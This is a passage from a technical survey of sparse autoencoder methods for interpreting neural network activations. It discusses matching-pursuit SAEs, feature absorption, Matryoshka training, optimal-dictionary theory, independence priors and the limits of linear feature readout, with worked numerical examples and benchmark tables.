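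Costa and colleagues see this as a hint of hierarchy, with coarse shapes first and details later. But MP always takes the best match first, so large contributions tend to come early even in data without a hierarchy. The same stroke can also appear in several digits, so a digit is not the parent of a stroke in the way that "animal" is the parent of "dog". An atom for a whole digit might even be a merged atom that has absorbed its strokes, leaving the stroke atoms to correct the differences.

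*From Flat to Hierarchical* also tests MP-SAE on the final layers of four image models: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. It trains the SAEs on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and each dictionary has 25 times as many atoms as the activations have dimensions. At the same sparsity, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs in all four models.

The atoms in MP-SAE's dictionaries overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, as measured by Tropp's cumulative coherence, but the atoms it activated together overlapped less. The paper takes this as a sign of conditional orthogonality, but absorption would produce the same pattern. In the dog example, p and m overlap by 0.71 and are never active together, while the correct atoms p and c don't overlap at all. So we can't tell from the overlaps whether MP-SAE has separated the parent from the child or merged them.

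The tests on vision-language models, which place pictures and captions in one shared space, asked a different question. The researchers trained SAEs on about 100,000 pictures and 500,000 captions, with five active atoms per input. They then gave each atom a modality score:

average activity on pictures / (average activity on pictures + average activity on captions)

Atoms with scores near 1 respond to pictures, and those with scores near 0 respond to captions. Standard SAEs mostly learned atoms with scores near 0 or 1. MP-SAE learned many atoms with intermediate scores in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The proposed explanation, similar to the argument about parents and children, is that once MP has subtracted what is specific to pictures or captions, the residual contains what they share.

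A score of 0.5 doesn't show that an atom represents the same concept in pictures and captions. An atom that responded equally to photographs of zebras and the word "zebra" would get that score, but so would one that responded equally to photographs of zebras and an unrelated word. Atoms that correct errors left by previously selected atoms could also be active on both pictures and captions. Comparing the pictures and captions that activate an atom most strongly would test more directly whether its meaning is the same in both.

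The paper's only language-model experiment used a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. MP-SAE's atoms overlapped in the same pattern as in the image models, but the researchers did not test for absorption.

### A test on Gemma

A larger test in December 2025 did measure absorption, and MP-SAE did badly. A researcher who later helped create SynthSAEBench trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 32,000 atoms and 300 million tokens. Two MP-SAEs stopped when the residual was small enough or when they reached a maximum, which was 300 picks for one and 400 for the other. Their average L0 was about 85 and 265, respectively. A third MP-SAE always made 85 picks. The researcher compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same L0 and training data.

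All the MP-SAEs reconstructed the activation vectors better than the BatchTopK SAEs, and the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed them worst. The MP-SAEs did worse than both on sparse probing, whether the classifier used one coefficient or sixteen. They also showed much more absorption than the BatchTopK SAEs, while the Matryoshka SAEs showed the least.

The MP-SAEs with a variable number of picks took about 24 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with about 2 hours for an ordinary SAE. Without a limit on the number of picks, training could take more than 100 hours. The version with exactly 85 picks trained more than three times as fast as the others, and its reconstructions were slightly better than those of the variable version with the same L0.

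The researcher advised against MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpretability but stressed that the analysis was not rigorous. Vafaii and colleagues cite the result as one of several cases where better reconstruction did not lead to better interpretability tools.

MP-SAE may have been at a disadvantage because the software let training change the length of its atoms. Atoms started at length one, but in the sparser MP-SAEs their length fell below one. Subtracting a shorter atom removes only part of its match with the residual, which weakens the competition. For example, an atom of length 0.9 keeps 19% of its score after MP subtracts it. Keeping every atom at length one would show how much this matters.

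### Why do the results differ?

Absorption could explain both the better reconstructions and the worse probing scores on Gemma. A merged atom represents two features with one pick, which leaves another pick to reduce the remaining error. But the parent atom is then inactive on some inputs where its concept is present, so a classifier that relies on the parent atom makes more mistakes.

Tests with known features partly support this explanation. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that MP-SAE reconstructed the data best but had poor MCC and F1 scores, while Matryoshka had the best feature scores despite poor reconstruction. They found the same pattern in deeper trees, with two children per feature and up to six levels below the root. The benchmark's true directions are close to random, and two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04. Most parents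 and children are therefore nearly perpendicular, but this was not enough for MP-SAE to get good feature scores.

The benchmark is also harder than the twenty-feature tree because many more features are active at once and most features have no atom of their own. Even a perfect encoder would have to leave those features out or represent them with mixed atoms.

Vafaii and colleagues used the same benchmark and found that the ranking depends on how much the features overlap, which increases as the number of dimensions falls. The table gives the average MCC over three training runs with 4,096 atoms.

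| Dimensions | MP-SAE | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| 512 | 0.707 | 0.697 | 0.741 |
| 384 | 0.696 | 0.623 | 0.712 |
| 256 | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.559 |

MP-SAE lost little accuracy as the overlap increased, and it clearly outperformed both alternatives at 256 dimensions. In the last section's test with one atom for each true feature, it also scored far above an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, which reached 0.583. But that Matryoshka SAE had about 5,000 inactive atoms, and the retuned version scored slightly higher than MP-SAE. The low score was therefore partly due to its training settings.

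These results suggest that competition alone doesn't explain the poor performance on Gemma. BeFOND also uses competition, and its MCC was higher than MP-SAE's at every size from 384 to 1,536 dimensions. But MCC averages over all atoms, whether or not they belong to a tree, so a high score doesn't rule out absorption. A researcher could measure absorption directly by counting how often a parent's atom is active on inputs where the child feature is active.

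The absorption metric used on Gemma comes close to this, but it is computed without knowledge of the true features. It comes from Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench test suite and uses spelling as its hierarchy. "Starts with S" is a parent, and individual words that start with S are its children. The metric identifies words where a classifier can read the first letter from the activation vector, but the SAE's main atoms for that letter are inactive and another atom supplies the letter's direction.

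This can also happen in MP when the dictionary is correct. Suppose the letter atom is s = (1, 0), the word atom is w = (0.6, 0.8), and the input is s + 2w = (2.2, 1.6). The word atom has the higher score, so MP picks it first, with a coefficient of 2.6 instead of 2. The residual is (0.64, −0.48), and the letter atom's score drops from 2.2 to 0.64, below its true coefficient of 1. If other atoms score higher and use up the remaining picks, the letter atom stays inactive. The metric could count this as absorption even though neither atom is merged.

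In both cases, someone reading the code sees the letter atom inactive when it should be active, but the remedies differ. If the dictionary is correct, refitting the coefficients or allowing more picks may be enough, but merged atoms require different training. Running another inference method with the same MP-SAE dictionary would help distinguish the two cases.

The probing result doesn't depend on the absorption metric. Chanin found that the newer probing test in SAEBench, the kind used on Gemma, was the most reliable of the suite's general quality measures. It clearly separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs throughout training. He left the absorption metric out of the audit because it measures one specific failure, not overall quality. MP-SAE's low probing scores are therefore stronger evidence of a practical problem than its absorption scores, but they don't identify the cause.

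### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs deal with absorption through the training objective and keep a one-pass encoder. They order their atoms and form nested groups. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the first 128 atoms, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Each group has to reconstruct the input without the atoms outside it, so training minimises

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m atoms. Some versions add a sparsity penalty for each group. The smallest group can lower its error most by representing common, general features, which leaves the specific ones to later atoms.

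Suppose the small group contains only the animal atom p, and the full dictionary also contains a second atom. If that atom is c, both atoms are active on a dog, and the small group reconstructs p but misses c, giving a squared error of 1. If the second atom is the merged atom m and p is inactive on dogs, the small group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. The full dictionary has no error in either case. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the training loss for every dog, which can outweigh the benefit of activating one atom instead of two.

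Minimizing the small group's error can also distort the parent. Suppose a parent p has three children, c₁, c₂ and c₃, each present on 20% of the parent's inputs, and all coefficients are 1. If the group has only one atom for this family, its error is lowest when that atom is proportional to the average input, p + 0.2(c₁ + c₂ + c₃). On an input with the first child, this leaves 0.8c₁ − 0.2c₂ − 0.2c₃ for the later atoms. The remainders for the first and second children have a cosine similarity of −0.39, even though the true child directions are perpendicular. This may be why the Matryoshka SAEs in the twenty-feature test learned siblings that pointed partly away from each other.

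Nobody has yet reported results for a combination of the two methods, and its effect would depend on whether each group has its own code. If MP ran separately for each group, the small group would pick p on a dog whether the full dictionary contained c or m. Its error would be 1 in both cases, so it would add no penalty for the merged atom. If the groups shared the code computed with all the atoms, MP would pick m and leave p inactive, and the small group's error would rise to 2.

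Another option is to make MP pick from the small group before it considers the other atoms. On a dog, it would subtract p first and leave c as the residual. The atom c would remove this residual completely, while m would leave a squared error of 0.5. The argument from conditional orthogonality requires picking general atoms first, which ordinary MP doesn't do.

Training such a model on Gemma at the same L0 would help explain MP-SAE's results. If absorption fell while reconstruction stayed good, the training objective would be the likely cause of the absorption. If the reconstruction advantage disappeared along with the absorption, that would suggest MP-SAE had reconstructed better partly because it merged parent features with their children.

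## When does a sparse decomposition impose structure of its own?

A sparse decomposition can impose structure through the objective it minimises, the assumption that inputs and features vary independently, and the rule that selects the active atoms. For example, because the objective rewards using few atoms, an "animal" atom can stay inactive on text about a dog even when the network represents both concepts, which is called absorption. Recognisable features can also come from regularities in the text, which researchers check for by decomposing the activations of randomly initialised networks.

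### Why optimal dictionaries contain no nested features

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever data it describes. The paper uses the classical objective of squared error plus a penalty on ‖z‖₁, with nonnegative coefficients, unit-length atoms, and a decoder that adds a constant offset to every reconstruction. Optimal codes for this objective are fixed points of LCA, so the conditions describe what ideal competitive inference would produce, which a one-pass encoder usually only approximates.

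One consequence is that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only while another feature is active. Take a parent atom p for "dog" and a child atom c for "labrador", with cosine similarity cos θ. We can change both slightly without changing any reconstruction. Replace c with c + εp, where ε is a small positive number, and lower p's coefficient on every input by ε times the coefficient of c. The penalty then changes as follows:

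- Lowering p's coefficients saves εm per input, where m is the average coefficient of c over all inputs.
- The new child atom is longer by about ε cos θ. Rescaling it to length one raises its coefficients, which costs εm cos θ.
- Where c is active without p, p's coefficient would become negative. To prevent this, we add εM to p's coefficient on every input, where M is the largest coefficient that c has while p is inactive. The decoder's offset cancels the addition in the reconstruction, but the penalty rises by εM.

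The original dictionary can be optimal only if the costs are at least as large as the saving, which means

1 − cos θ ≤ M/m

If every input with a labrador also activates "dog", M is zero. The condition then holds only if cos θ is 1, meaning the two atoms are identical. If they differ, moving part of "dog" into the labrador atom lowers the penalty. Training can continue in that direction until the dog atom covers only the other breeds, or until each breed has its own atom.

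The opposite change, which moves part of p out of c, gives a lower limit, so with two features the whole condition is an interval. 1 − cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values that the coefficient of c, divided by its average m, takes on inputs where p is inactive. Sparse features that vary independently easily satisfy this condition, because each covers its full range while the other is inactive. Two features that are never inactive together violate it if their atoms point in nearly the same direction.

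In a larger dictionary, each input on which p is inactive gives a list of every feature's coefficient divided by its average. The values of 1 − cos θ between p and all the atoms form another list. The condition requires this list to be a weighted average of the input lists, which means it must lie in their convex hull.

A dictionary can also impose structure by leaving out a feature. If it has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", an optimal dictionary mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog atom, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network.

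Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in a larger dictionary into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. The network may still have a general concept of base64, because the objective removes nested features from a dictionary whether or not the network has them. Their absence is therefore no evidence against a hierarchy in the network.

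### Do trained dictionaries meet the conditions?

Dorrell tested an SAE with 24,576 atoms on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On OpenWebText, the web text that the SAE was trained on, none of the 14 million ordered pairs of the 3,700 most active features violated the condition. With a lower activity cutoff that included 8,800 features, none of the 77 million pairs violated it either.

This test is fairly easy to pass. If "labrador" has a coefficient of 1 on 2% of inputs, m is 0.02. A single input with "labrador" but not "dog" raises M/m from 0 to 50, while 1 − cos θ is at most 2. The result rules out strict nesting among the tested features, but a child feature could still be active almost only when its parent is.

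English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but German and French Wikipedia and computer code did. In English text, one parent feature responded to foreign words such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". In French text it was active almost everywhere, so a grammar feature appeared to be nested inside it. When such grammar features were active on OpenWebText, the parent was almost always inactive, in one case for 2,115 of 2,129 activations. Someone who studied only the French text could mistake the apparent nesting for a hierarchy of concepts in GPT-2.

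Applying the same SAE to other layers also caused violations, with more at layers farther from layer 8. Dorrell counted no violating pairs at layers 7 and 9, 3 at layer 10, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. Most of the violations at layer 6 involved one parent that was active on every early token in a text, whereas at layer 8 that parent was active on only some of them. A violation is therefore a warning that a dictionary no longer fits the data, but passing the test shows only that the dictionary is consistent with its own objective.

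### Why wider dictionaries keep splitting features

Suppose that two atoms with coefficients z₁ and z₂ rebuild an activation vector x. A single atom pointing along x could do the same with a coefficient of ‖x‖, the length of x. By the triangle inequality,

‖x‖ ≤ z₁ + z₂

with equality only if the two atoms point the same way. The merged dog atom in the last section lowered the penalty in this way. With enough atoms available, the objective therefore favours one active atom per vector, even when two separate features made it.

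Vectors on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share an atom, and vectors closer to the offset than λ need none. The number of rays in the data therefore limits how much splitting occurs. In one of Dorrell's tests, the data formed a cross in two dimensions, and a dictionary with 30 atoms used only four of them, one for each arm. Language model activations are unlikely to be so simple. If two features vary independently in strength, their sums cover every direction between them, so each new atom can lower the penalty a little further.

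Splitting can also produce atoms that represent combinations of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six atoms can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine atoms, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary gives a sparser code, although the network has only the six simple features.

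The paper looks for such combinations in language models by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. The second SAE breaks an atom for "Einstein" into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". This suggests that the Einstein atom is not a basic unit, but it doesn't prove that the network builds Einstein from those parts, because the second SAE also has a sparse objective and could impose a decomposition of its own.

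Wider dictionaries also capture information that narrower ones miss. The same paper describes moving atoms one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 atoms to one with 768, both trained on GPT-2 Small. Atoms with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction. More similar atoms tended to make it worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Comparing widths can separate new information from finer divisions of what the smaller dictionary already represents. It doesn't identify a correct width, and the paper recommends trying several and choosing one that suits the task.

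### Dividing a circle into categories

Suppose that activation vectors lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. They vary continuously, so the data contain no categories. If a code may use only one atom and gives it the best coefficient, its squared error is sin² of the angle between the vector and the atom. With N evenly spaced atoms, the worst-placed vector lies halfway between two of them, at an angle of 180°/N. The error there is

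sin²(180°/N)

Eight atoms give a worst error of 0.146 and sixteen give 0.038. A researcher who looked at the inputs for each atom would find eight neat categories in the first case and sixteen in the second. Rotating all the atoms by 10° would move every boundary without changing the worst error, so two training runs could find different categories that describe the data equally well.

Competition makes the categories sharper. The table compares LCA at λ = 0.1 with a one-pass rule that activates an atom whenever its dot product with the input is above 0.1.

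| Atoms | Worst squared error with one atom | Arc that activates an atom in LCA | Arc that activates it in the one-pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 169° | 169° |
| 8 | 0.146 | 85° | 169° |
| 16 | 0.038 | 43° | 169° |

With four atoms, neighbours are perpendicular and don't inhibit each other, so the two rules agree. Adding more atoms brings neighbours closer together, and their inhibition narrows each atom's arc in LCA. The atoms become more selective, which usually counts in a method's favour, but here the extra selectivity comes entirely from the number of atoms.

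One-pass SAEs can also learn narrow arcs if training adjusts their weights. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 atoms on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. The larger SAEs divided the circle into smaller pieces and reached a slightly lower loss. Adding atoms could keep reducing the loss until there were dozens on the circle.

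Dividing a continuous shape among many atoms could use up atoms needed for rare features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a continuous shape for which more atoms always improved the fit, and all the other features were simple directions. A dictionary with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features because most of the atoms went to dividing up the shape. But when the shape's points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, their trained SAEs stopped dividing it early. They leave open which case is closer to real networks.

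Curved features do occur in language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where activation vectors for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week form smooth curves or surfaces. Gradually moving an activation vector from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. This is causal evidence that the shape is continuous, and it gives no reason to think that the boundaries between atoms mark real divisions in the representation.

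A sparse code can represent such a shape without dividing it into narrow categories. Four atoms pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly if two can be active at once. Bhalla and colleagues use "capture" for a small, fixed group of atoms representing a whole shape, and "tiling" for each atom covering one region. They found that SAEs often mix the two, with many redundant atoms active and no compact group that represents the shape. Their guarantee of capture applies only when coherence is below 1/(2k − 1) for a shape that spans k dimensions. This is another form of Tropp's bound, and dictionaries with nearly identical or opposite atoms don't satisfy it.

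On synthetic data, the shapes could still be recovered by grouping atoms according to how often they were active together or only one at a time. When the code is very sparse, atoms that tile a circle are rarely active together, so grouping them only by joint activity could miss the shape.

### The assumption of independence

A sparsity penalty adds up the activity in a code, and over many inputs it adds up the penalties for the separate codes. From a Bayesian point of view, minimising this total is equivalent to assuming a prior probability proportional to

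exp(−λ Σₜ Σᵢ |zₜᵢ|)

where t numbers the inputs and i the atoms. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior treats every coefficient as independent of all the others. A code in which "France" accompanies "Paris" is no more probable beforehand than one in which "France" accompanies "zebra". The same holds between inputs, because nothing in the penalty links one token's code to the next.

Under this prior, neighbouring activation vectors that are similar can still have similar codes, so the codes need not be independent. But when two codes fit one vector about equally well, the neighbouring vectors don't affect the choice between them.

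Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, studied the consequences in image models, which divide a picture into small square patches and compute an activation vector for each. Neighbouring patches often show the same object, yet standard SAEs often use different atoms for them, which leaves holes in the region that a feature should cover. The SAE's objective does not measure this problem, since shuffling all the patches of a picture together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged.

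An alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each code into two parts. One part comes from the neighbouring patches and changes gradually across the picture, and the other represents what is new in the patch. On synthetic data with known features, Spatial-SAE had a higher MCC than the matching standard SAE in 96% of comparisons, averaged across four types of SAE. The data suited the method because they contained smooth regions and local details, although they did not follow its assumptions exactly.

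Spatial-SAE also detected labelled objects better in photographs, using activation vectors from the image model DINOv2. With TopK selection, the average F1 of the best atom for each object type rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's F1. The reconstructions got worse, mainly in fine details. Fragmentation seems to be at least partly a product of the method, because a different assumption reduced it on the same activation vectors. But an objective that rewards smooth regions can also impose them, and smooth features tend to score better against labels that cover whole objects.

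A similar problem arises with text, because a TopK SAE uses the same number of atoms at every token even though later tokens may need more. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) showed that the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance in a language model's activation vector. The vectors also vary along more dimensions later in a text, which suggests that they carry more information as context builds up.

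Limiting L0 can make codes jump between similar inputs. If the activation vectors near some point vary in at least as many dimensions as the code has active atoms, an accurate SAE must use different codes for some nearby points. The activation vector can therefore change smoothly from one token to the next while the set of active atoms changes abruptly.

Lubana and colleagues built an SAE that splits each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. They tested it on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Codes from standard SAEs grouped the words according to the misleading first reading, while the predictable part of the new code grouped them correctly. The new SAE reconstructed the activation vectors about as well as a standard one, so reconstruction error alone could not have shown which SAE's assumptions were better.

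The new method still assumes that the part of each activation that context doesn't predict is independent across tokens, as its designers acknowledge. It also computes the predictable part from earlier tokens, which favours codes that change slowly. Standard LCA does not solve the problem, because its atoms compete to explain one activation vector at a time.

### What the selection rule can and cannot detect

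Even with a fixed dictionary, the encoder limits the activation patterns a feature can have. Hindupur and colleagues (2025), whose work Dorrell summarises, studied how the choice of encoder, such as TopK or JumpReLU, determines which concepts an SAE can extract. In the simplest cases, these limits follow directly from the encoder's formula.

A ReLU atom is active wherever w · x + b is positive, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It cannot be active on (2, 0) and inactive on both (1, 0) and (3, 0), so it cannot pick out a concept that the network represents by a medium strength. If TopK scores are plain dot products, a vector's length has no effect on which atoms are selected, because scaling up the vector multiplies every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) therefore activate the same atoms, with different coefficients.

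The flat boundary may also explain why the SAEs of Michaud and colleagues stopped dividing the circle when its radius varied. Suppose a ReLU atom is active when its dot product with the input exceeds 0.9. It covers an arc of 52° at radius 1 but 127° at radius 2, so no single threshold gives a slice of constant width. With eight atoms and λ = 0.1, an LCA atom covers between 81° and 88° at every radius from 0.5 to 2. Competitive inference could keep dividing a shape that a ReLU SAE does not divide, so the reassuring result for ReLU SAEs may not apply to competitive inference.

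Competition can also make codes unstable. For example, two atoms 8° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If an input of length 1 turns from the first towards the second, LCA with λ = 0.1 uses only the first atom until the input has turned 0.4°, and only the second after 7.6°. Between these points the input moves 0.13, while the code changes from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9), a distance of 1.27. The code moves about ten times as far as the input, so a little noise could decide which feature appears to be active.

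Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that this instability makes training harder, because a one-pass encoder cannot follow such abrupt changes. Some atoms then never become active, which they call feature starvation. An inactive ReLU atom receives no gradient, so it stays inactive without special measures.

The proposed remedy is a version of the elastic net, a method from statistics. It adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, λ₂‖z‖², which is lower when two overlapping atoms share the activity than when one has all of it. It also lowers the ordinary sparsity penalty for atoms that have often been strongly active. The table compares the elastic net with TopK SAEs at similar L0. Neither method used extra steps to revive inactive atoms. The synthetic atoms overlapped strongly.

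| Data | L0, about | Inactive atoms, TopK | Inactive atoms, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |

A fixed set of 1,024 true atoms generated the synthetic data, and the learned dictionary was the same size, but TopK left nearly all of the learned atoms unused. The number of active atoms in a trained dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how many features the data contain.

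The elastic net left fewer atoms inactive in three of the four comparisons, but it explained less of the variance on both language models, and much less on Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret its features better. The squared penalty also introduces its own bias. The elastic net tends to activate both of two similar atoms, while lateral competition tends to activate only one, so a pair of features could be active together because of the penalty rather than the network.

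### When an odd feature is real

Some features that break the expected pattern are not mistakes of the method. SAEs often learn some dense features, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These features are hard to interpret and conflict with the aim of a sparse code, so researchers suspected they were accidents of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense atoms from the layer 25 activations of Gemma-2-2B, then trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense atoms did not have this effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 atoms. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

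If the training procedure alone had produced dense features, the new SAE should have learned them again, so the experiment shows that something in the activation vectors causes them. It doesn't show that Gemma uses that subspace, but other tests by Sun and colleagues suggest that Gemma uses parts of it. Removing one pair of dense directions lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning that it spread its probability over fewer next tokens. The effect was much smaller when they held a later rescaling step fixed, which suggests that the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence through that step. Some similar directions had almost no effect.

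Other dense features seem to change their meaning with the context. One pair followed facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one feature or the other, and a language model judged which feature's examples the new text resembled. For the clearest pairs, the judge was undecided in about 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A fixed label for each atom would not capture this change in meaning, even if the atom's direction were correct.

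The form of these features still depends partly on the method. Most of the densest ones come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Dorrell's theory explains why. Suppose a quantity varies evenly between −1 and 1 along one direction. A single atom with the offset at −1 needs an average coefficient of 1, while two opposite atoms with the offset at 0 need an average total of only 0.5, so the pair has the lower penalty. If the quantity were at its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, the best offset would be at that value and one atom would be enough.

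The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative coefficients. The direction comes from Gemma's activation vectors, but requiring nonnegative coefficients splits it into two features.

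## Could the network itself use a feature that only competition can find?

Activations affect a language model's output only through what later layers do with them. The next layer takes dot products with its weights and applies simple nonlinear functions, whereas LCA or FISTA may run for hundreds of steps on one activation vector. A solver could therefore recover a feature that is present in the activations but that the model cannot use. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls a feature linearly superposed if a linear decoder can recover it to a set accuracy, and non-linearly superposed if recovering it requires a non-linear decoder. The objection to competitive methods is that the model may have no access to non-linearly superposed features.

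### The case for a weak method

Bricken and colleagues deliberately used what they called a "weak dictionary learning algorithm", the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They chose it because it scales and because they worried that iterative methods might recover features "which the model itself cannot access". They argued that exact compressed sensing, the recovery of a long sparse code from a shorter vector, is NP-hard, so the network certainly isn't doing it. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that multiplies by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinearity, so they expected it to be about as good as the model at recovering features from superposition.

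The NP-hardness of the exact problem is not an argument against LCA or FISTA, because both minimise an energy with the easier ‖z‖₁ penalty instead. The comparison with an MLP layer is a better argument, because each output of a ReLU encoder has the same formula as a ReLU neuron in the next layer. If no encoder weights can recover a feature, no single neuron of this kind can either. The transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied also had only one layer, so no later layer could have finished the decoding.

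### What a single neuron would read

Suppose a model stores a million features as random directions of length one in 4,096 dimensions, and 100 of them are active with coefficient 1. A neuron reads a feature by taking the dot product with its direction. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/4,096, so the interference from 100 active features has a standard deviation of

√(100/4,096) = 0.156

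Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give the same scaling, √(k/M) for k active features in M dimensions.

An active feature scores about 1, and an inactive one's score is only interference. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Interference exceeds that threshold with a probability of about 0.0007, so about 690 of the million inactive features would appear active, nearly seven times the number that are active.

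The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.74, we would expect only one false alarm, and the neurons would miss about five of the 100 active features. A single dot product therefore works fairly well when all active features are equally strong. If their coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold that allows one false alarm is 0.43, and the neurons miss about 43 of the 100. Competition can help most with weak features, which are also the ones a neuron in the next layer is most likely to miss.

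Real features may interfere more than random ones. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) examined 40 released weight matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders, and calculated the lowest average squared interference that any linear readout could achieve for each. In all 40, this figure was higher than for random directions in a matrix of the same shape, by roughly 0.5% to 20%. If interference were 20% higher, spread evenly over the features, the 690 false alarms would rise to about 1,750. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.7% of the theoretical minimum, so most of the excess seems to come from what the model has learned. However, an SAE's atoms need not match the model's own features, and splitting one feature into several similar atoms would also increase interference.

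### How many dimensions does linear reading need?

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product recovers each feature's coefficient to within a fixed error. With at most k of K features active, non-linear methods can succeed with the order of k ln(K/k) dimensions given earlier for random dictionaries. Linear recovery needs at least on the order of

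(k²/ln k) × ln(K/k)

The k² arises for the same reason as in the coherence guarantees: the method has to work for every set of k features, including one whose overlaps with a reading direction all add up. Each overlap must then be at most about 1/k, which requires roughly k² dimensions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used these formulas to get the earlier estimates for 100 active features out of a million. They point out that a typical width of 4,096 is well above the 920 dimensions estimated for non-linear recovery and far below the 20,000 estimated for linear recovery. Both estimates leave out the constants. The linear theorem also doesn't strictly cover this example, because with these numbers it applies only to error tolerances above 2.2, and the coefficients are at most 1. Garg and colleagues state a similar bound for on/off features that does cover the example. They also show that adding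 an offset and a ReLU to each dot product doesn't improve the scaling.

A ReLU can still help a lot on average. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension, one pointing up and the other down. A ReLU neuron for each direction can separate them, except when both are active. As the features become rarer, these neurons recover almost all of the features' variance, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A guarantee that covers every combination must also hold for the rare inputs on which both are active.

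The demand that reading work for every combination may therefore be too strict. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead how many dimensions are enough for one fixed set of active features when the directions are random. Without noise, and with ε as the largest acceptable error, all the dot products are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if

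M ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2K/δ)

This grows in proportion to k instead of k². For the million features, with an error of at most 0.5 and a 90% chance of success, it gives about 13,400 dimensions for 100 active features and 1,340 for 10. A width of 4,096 allows about 30 active features.

At this width, a formula from Ivanitskiy and colleagues gives a similar limit for the stricter demand. If a million directions could be spread so evenly that every pair overlapped equally, one ReLU step would recover every combination of up to 32 on/off features. Doubling the width would double Vompa's limit but raise this one by only about 40%.

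If models read features linearly, training probably favors making the features they need easy to read, by making them stronger, rarer or better separated. A good one-pass encoder could then find everything the model uses. Competition might still estimate the coefficients more accurately, but any feature that only competition could find would be information the model stores without using. Elhage and colleagues note that compressed sensing algorithms are much more powerful than one linear step with a nonlinearity. Competitive methods could therefore show how much information the activations contain but overstate how much of it the next layer can read.

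### Can several layers remove the interference?

Most language models have dozens of layers, and each could remove some of the interference left by earlier ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that such layers can exist. The paper's error-correction layer receives on/off features in superposition and returns them with less interference. It can handle up to about M^1.5 features in M dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network can carry out a long series of steps by alternating these layers with layers that compute logical operations. Without correction, the errors could grow exponentially.

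*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) constructs a network that computes many ANDs of pairs of features without error. The network needs only a fixed number of layers, and several copies can run in sequence. Vompa also cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can implement an iterative decoder similar to LISTA, the learned version of ISTA.

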